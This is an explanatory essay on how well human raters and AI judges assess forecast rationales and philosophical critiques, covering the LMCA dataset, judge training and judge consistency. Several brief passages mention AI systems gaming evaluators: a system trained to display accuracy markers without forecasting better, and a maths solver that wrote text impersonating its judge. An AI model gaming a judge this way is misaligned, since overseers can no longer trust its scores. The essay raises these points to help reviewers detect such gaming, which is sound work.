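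In the last season of the tournament, forecasters on a parallel platform rated some of the rationales for usefulness on a five-point scale, following a checklist that included comparison classes, sources of evidence and other people's views. Karvetski's team analysed 5,190 rationales that had at least three ratings each. The correlation between a rationale's average rating and the forecast's accuracy was only 0.07, and within the top two thirds, ratings didn't distinguish better forecasts from worse ones.

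Raters rewarded most of the right things, giving higher marks to facts and lower marks to gut feeling. But they also gave higher marks to longer rationales, even though length had essentially no relation to a forecast's accuracy. The correlation between length and ratings was 0.62, with length measured as the square root of the word count so that an extra sentence matters less in a long rationale. Extreme confidence was the strongest warning sign of inaccuracy after the researchers accounted for the other patterns, yet it barely affected the ratings. Raters also often disagreed with each other. When the researchers split the scale into "above 3" and "3 or below", two raters put a rationale on the same side 69% of the time.

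The comparison with the markers isn't quite fair to the raters, who saw the rationale without the probability, whereas GPT-4o saw both. Agreement between the two had the largest positive weight in the markers' combined score, and the raters couldn't judge it. The researchers had also tuned the markers' weights to predict accuracy in earlier seasons, while the raters were asked about usefulness. The 0.07 is good evidence that "useful" doesn't mean "accurate", but weaker evidence that people can't recognise an accurate forecast.

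The 2025 study supports this more cautious reading. It had 42,809 rationales on 24 new questions, and people rated how much each rationale helped them update their own forecasts. These ratings were slightly more accurate than the markers for single forecasts but less accurate for forecasters. People still preferred longer rationales, with a correlation of 0.53. The questions resolved well after GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model couldn't have remembered the outcomes, which had been a serious worry about the older tournament. The markers were only slightly less accurate without that possibility.

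An AI system can easily produce extra length, so a reviewer comparing two memos should ask for both at the same length. She should also look at the probability and the reasons together. If the reasons would fit 3% and 20% equally well, as they did in the forecast about colds, her favourable impression of the writing is little evidence that the number is right.

### Do the markers work on AI-written forecasts?

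People wrote the rationales in all of these studies, and the markers will probably do worse on text by AI systems. The markers mostly help by catching rationales with obvious faults, such as relying purely on gut feeling. Current models rarely write like that, so their bad forecasts may score as well as their good ones. A developer could also train a system to display the markers without improving its forecasts.

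Researchers could settle this with a fairly simple test: score the rationales for many resolved forecasts by one AI system, then check whether the scores predict which forecasts were more accurate. Using a single system matters because stronger models both write and forecast better, which would produce a correlation even if the rationales contained no information about individual forecasts. About 215 forecasts on unrelated questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.19, and about 1,600 would give the same chance of detecting one of 0.07.

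The closest evidence comes from *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, in which an AI judge scored GPT-5 0.95 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on combining evidence. The two models differed by only 0.12 on choosing sources and scored the same on extracting evidence from them. GPT-5 also made better forecasts, so good AI forecasts may differ from bad ones more in how they weigh evidence than in how they find it. But these scores compare whole models, and a reviewer needs to know whether a particular memo is better or worse than the same system's usual work.

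Another approach looks at how a system's probability changes as it reasons. A forecaster who uses evidence well can't predict which way new evidence will move her estimate, because she would already have made any change she could foresee. Her starting probability therefore shouldn't predict the direction of her later revisions. If a model's estimates tend to move from 70% up to 80% and from 30% down to 20%, its reasoning is entrenching its initial views. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests models for this on forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, and on debates from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Like the coherence checks, this test doesn't require knowing the outcomes. A reviewer would need the system's early and late probabilities on a few dozen questions, because a single upward revision doesn't show entrenchment.

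### Rating arguments when there is no outcome

People who disagree about a philosophical conclusion can often agree on whether an objection to it is any good. For example, one objection to utilitarianism is that it gives no clear answers when there could be infinitely many people. Supporters and opponents can agree that this is a real problem, but that it hardly matters to someone who has defended the theory only for finite cases. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, used this idea to test AI judges without deciding who is right about utilitarianism.

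Their dataset, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), consists of short texts that defend a position, critiques of those texts, and experts' ratings of the critiques from 0 to 1. The topics include decision theory, ethics, politics and AI safety. An expert typically spends 5 to 15 minutes rating a short critique.

| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
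| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can tell what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique adds nothing, such as a complaint about ignored "complexities" that names none |

Raters also record whether the critique sticks to a single issue. They give it an overall score by multiplying centrality by strength, then adjusting for insight, clarity, errors and padding.

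One position in the dataset is that a moral conclusion can be derived from purely factual premises. Its example is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave the critique a centrality of 1, because the position fails if either premise is a moral claim. But two gave it a strength of 0 and the other 0.1, because anyone can report what Aunt Dahlia believes without agreeing that Bertie has a duty. Their overall scores were 0, 0 and 0.05.

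Another critique is aimed at the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do, and that is a moral claim. The experts gave this critique 1 for both centrality and strength, and 0.95 to 1 overall. Claude Opus 4, an AI judge from 2025, badly misjudged the first critique. It gave that critique 0.9 for both strength and overall score, with a fluent explanation of how the premise "smuggles in" moral content.

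Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. If half of the position depends on a claim and the critique half refutes that claim, the product is 0.25, so someone who had found the position convincing should become a quarter less confident in it.

Using the product also means that raters don't have to agree on how to rate centrality and strength separately. Suppose a critic says that approval voting, in which people can vote for several candidates, fails an important test for voting systems, when the test isn't really important. One rater may read this as an attack on approval voting itself and give it high centrality and low strength. Another may read it only as a claim that approval voting fails the test, which is true but hardly matters, and give it high strength and low centrality. Both get a product near zero. Cooper and colleagues therefore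 don't ask raters to agree on the two numbers separately, and they score AI judges only on the product.

A critique can also be correct without weakening the position much. One critique in the dataset explains that approval voting sometimes forces people to vote strategically, contrary to what the position claims. Four experts rated its correctness at 0.96 or higher but gave it overall scores of only 0.27 to 0.35, because the position also gives other reasons to favour approval voting.

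### How much does a flaw matter?

The same two ratings, centrality and strength, can rank the flaws in a forecast. With other routes included, the chance of a drug shortage was 10.7%. It would be 5% if stocks could not run out. That is 53% lower, so the claim that stocks would run out has a centrality of 0.53. The memo's missing source lowers the probability of that step from 0.5 to the base rate of 0.3, a 40% cut, so the objection has a strength of 0.4.

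The product is 0.53 × 0.4 = 0.21, and the forecast does fall by 21%, from 10.7% to 8.4%. The match is exact because the total changes linearly with any single step.

| Objection | Centrality | Strength | Product | Chance of a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plant's owner is not in debt | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10.7% |
| The stock figure has no source | 0.53 | 0.4 | 0.21 | 8.4% |
| Records show large stocks | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 5.6% |

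The objection about debts may be completely true, but no number in the memo depends on it. The objections about stocks attack the same claim, but evidence of large stocks does more than twice as much damage as pointing out a missing source. This fits the difference between rebutting a claim and undercutting it. The rubric has a similar rule for philosophical critiques, under which raters should give low strength to an objection that merely calls a claim unjustified, unless the claim is doubtful on its face.

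When applying this method to forecasts, a reviewer should record whether each objection raises or lowers the forecast, and by how much. The LMCA rubric measures only how far a critique refutes a position, but some flaws, such as the memo's neglect of other routes to a shortage, make a forecast too low. The product also doesn't show whether an objection affects the decision. The objection about the missing source lowers this forecast below the hospital group's 10% threshold, but if the memo had put the chance at 40%, an objection with the same product would not have changed the decision.

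### How close AI judges come to the experts

By August 2026, LMCA had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. According to Epoch AI, which publishes models' results on it, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. A model that judged every critique as well as possible would score only about 85, because the experts' ratings contain some noise.

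LMCA provides 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues launched that month. The consistency test ACCoRD makes up another 20%. The remaining 20% comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, such as how to act when someone can predict the choice accurately. The estimated ceiling for the whole index is

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

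Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on 10 August, at 73.6 (±2.1 points). Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 and showed no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues extrapolated loosely from this and expected models to start reaching the LMCA ceiling in about August 2027. The LMCA score is more relevant than the index for choosing a judge of arguments. For instance, Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly, which raises its index score but doesn't show that it can distinguish a serious objection from a weak one.

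The first results, from 2025, are mostly of historical interest. Cooper's team counted how often a model misordered pairs of critiques of the same position, giving more weight to pairs that the expert had rated further apart. Random ratings had an error of 0.173. GPT-5 had the lowest error, 0.080, and GPT-4.1 Nano did no better than random.

At the time, extra reasoning hardly helped. It lowered the error of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers guessed that developers had trained this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it didn't carry over. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* later found more benefit in a small test of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, whose error fell from 0.065 when it answered directly to 0.050 when it reasoned first. A reviewer using a current model should probably let it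 reason.

Models in 2025 were also much better at ranking critiques than at scoring them accurately, a weakness worth checking for in newer judges. Only a few of the best models had a lower squared error than a baseline that gave every critique the dataset's average score of just over 0.3. So asking a model which of several objections is the most damaging is safer than asking it to rate how damaging one objection is from 0 to 1.

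### Training a judge

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* also describes an attempt to improve a judge directly, by fine-tuning Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, to predict the experts' ratings. The model rates a critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, and the researchers average the digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Because the model doesn't need to write out any reasoning, the researchers could train it without asking the experts to explain each rating.

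The researchers repeated the experiment with five different splits of the data into training and test sets. The trained judge did better than the original every time and closed about half of the gap to Opus 4.8. On one split, training for longer cut the error from 0.111 to 0.053, compared with 0.076 for the standard amount of training. The researchers had therefore stopped training too early in the main experiments, and a modest number of expert ratings may be enough to train a good judge.

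Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set included 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower.

| Author of the bad critique | Number | Original model scored it 0.9 or higher | Trained model scored it 0.9 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 58 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 10% | 0% |

An untrained judge gave a near-perfect score to almost a third of the worthless AI-written objections. Someone who asks one model to criticise a memo and another to check the criticism is in a similar position, but the error rate there may be somewhat lower. Cooper's team picked some AI-written critiques for the dataset because earlier judges had disagreed about them or rated them highly, so these critiques were more likely than usual to mislead a judge.

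The trained model could have learned a shortcut, such as giving low scores to anything that sounds like AI. That would work quite well in LMCA, where AI-written critiques are usually weak and the research team's long critiques are nearly always strong. To test for this, the researchers had the critiques reworded. The trained model kept its advantage, so it can't be relying only on particular phrases, but it could still be relying on something that survives rewording, such as how specific a critique is. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed after the standard training, and the trained model did worse than the original in two of the five divisions. The model from the longer training run did well in both languages.

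The researchers hope to use such judges to train models that write better arguments. They expect these models to exploit the judge's weaknesses, as the maths solver did when it wrote text impersonating the judge. A reviewer should therefore be careful about using a judge to assess a memo from a system that its developer trained against the same judge. The memo may score well because it is good or because it has features that the judge overrates.

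### How good are the experts?

LMCA scores depend largely on one person's ratings. Emery Cooper, who works on conceptual research at Redwood Research, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. Other researchers gave about 700 more ratings, so most critiques have only hers. A model could therefore raise its score by learning Cooper's tastes, even where other experts would disagree with her.

Between four and six people independently rated 52 critiques, then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. The researchers measured how far each person's ratings were from the group's final average across all parts of the rubric. The average distance was 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion, depending on the person, and 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. GPT-5's was 0.17. This comparison favors the humans, because their own ratings are part of the average and GPT-5's are not. A separate comparison avoids this problem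 by measuring distance from Cooper's first ratings instead. On 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld had rated, Oesterheld's ratings were 0.14 from hers and GPT-5's were 0.21 from hers.

Most large disagreements among the experts came from reading a text differently, and discussion usually resolved them, but a few remained. In one case, the position was that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary, and the critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. The experts gave the critique overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. They disagreed partly about whether anyone who holds the position must already have considered this objection and accepted the loss of that choice. The gap between 0.13 and 0.70 is far larger than the typical error of a good AI judge, so an AI judge's agreement with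 experts on a critique like this one depends on which expert it is compared with.

Agreement also can't show that the experts are right. Most of the raters work in the same small field, some on the same team. If they share a mistaken view about what makes a good argument in decision theory, a model that copies the mistake will score higher than one that avoids it. Discussion could also spread such a mistake, although the raters were told to change their minds only for reasons to do with the arguments, not because others disagreed. Cooper also rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the best AI judges, which could have moved some of her ratings towards the models' views. In the test with 52 critiques, she thought seeing the models' answers added little beyond rechecking her work.

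Outcomes would reveal a shared mistake of this kind, so the forecasting studies are valuable despite their small correlations. The tournament's raters were experienced forecasters with a checklist that the organisers had refined over four seasons, but they still gave long rationales too much credit. Measuring that error required knowing which forecasts turned out to be accurate.

### Judging a plan is harder than judging an objection

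Opus 5 had the top score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index but did poorly on a related task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models agree with experienced AI safety researchers about which of two research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 is better. Claude Fable 5 chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and Opus 5 was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Other researchers chose the preferred proposal about 77% of the time.

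The test has only 92 pairs, so each model's score could be off by about 10 points and the ranking of the models means little. Fable 5 also reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models pay too much attention to how neatly a proposal answers its question, which would hurt them most when both proposals answer the same question. Still, nearly every model scored within two standard errors of chance.

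A likely reason for the contrast is that LMCA critiques contain most of what a judge needs. Whether the objection to Aunt Dahlia's argument works depends on the meaning of a few sentences, but the value of a research project depends on what would happen if somebody tried it, which a judge can't learn from the proposal. Reviewing the drug memo involves both kinds of judgment. A model may be good at noticing that the owner's debts don't affect the 0.5, and much worse at judging whether a factory could add a night shift.

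Four human researchers rated each group of proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. At first, the chance that a researcher from the other pair would share a preference was only 53%. It rose to 68% for preferences that researchers still felt strongly about after the discussion. Counting only proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five then raised it to the final 77%. Some early disagreements had simple causes, such as one person misreading a proposal. An organisation that relies on human reviewers can do the same with little effort by having two people review a memo separately, discuss it, and then say how sure they are of each objection.

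### Choosing how to ask

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that AI judges become more lenient when given a whole checklist at once instead of one item at a time. In one example, an AI system had told a user to try melatonin on a 10-year-old for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked a long set of rules that included it. Every model in the study became less consistent as the list got longer. Clearer rules and further training reliably helped, but prompts that asked for structured reasoning did not.

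Karvetski's team scored all sixty patterns in a single request. When they asked about one pattern at a time, GPT-4o's scores matched the earlier ones only 60% of the time. The team suspects that seeing related patterns together helps a model tell them apart, and they may be right, since "fact based" is easier to apply next to its opposite. But they didn't report which method predicted accuracy better. For a reviewer, missing a fatal flaw is usually worse than reading a false alarm, so it makes sense to ask about the most serious faults separately.

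Before trusting a judge with dozens of objections to the drug memo, the reviewer can test it on the three in the table above, since she has already worked out how much each one matters. She gives it the memo and asks it several times to rank the objections, changing their order each time. It should put the warehouse records first and the owner's debts last. Then she has the objection about the debts rewritten as three polished paragraphs and cuts the one about the records to a single blunt sentence. If the judge now ranks the debts higher, it is responding to the writing, and she will have to sort the objections herself.
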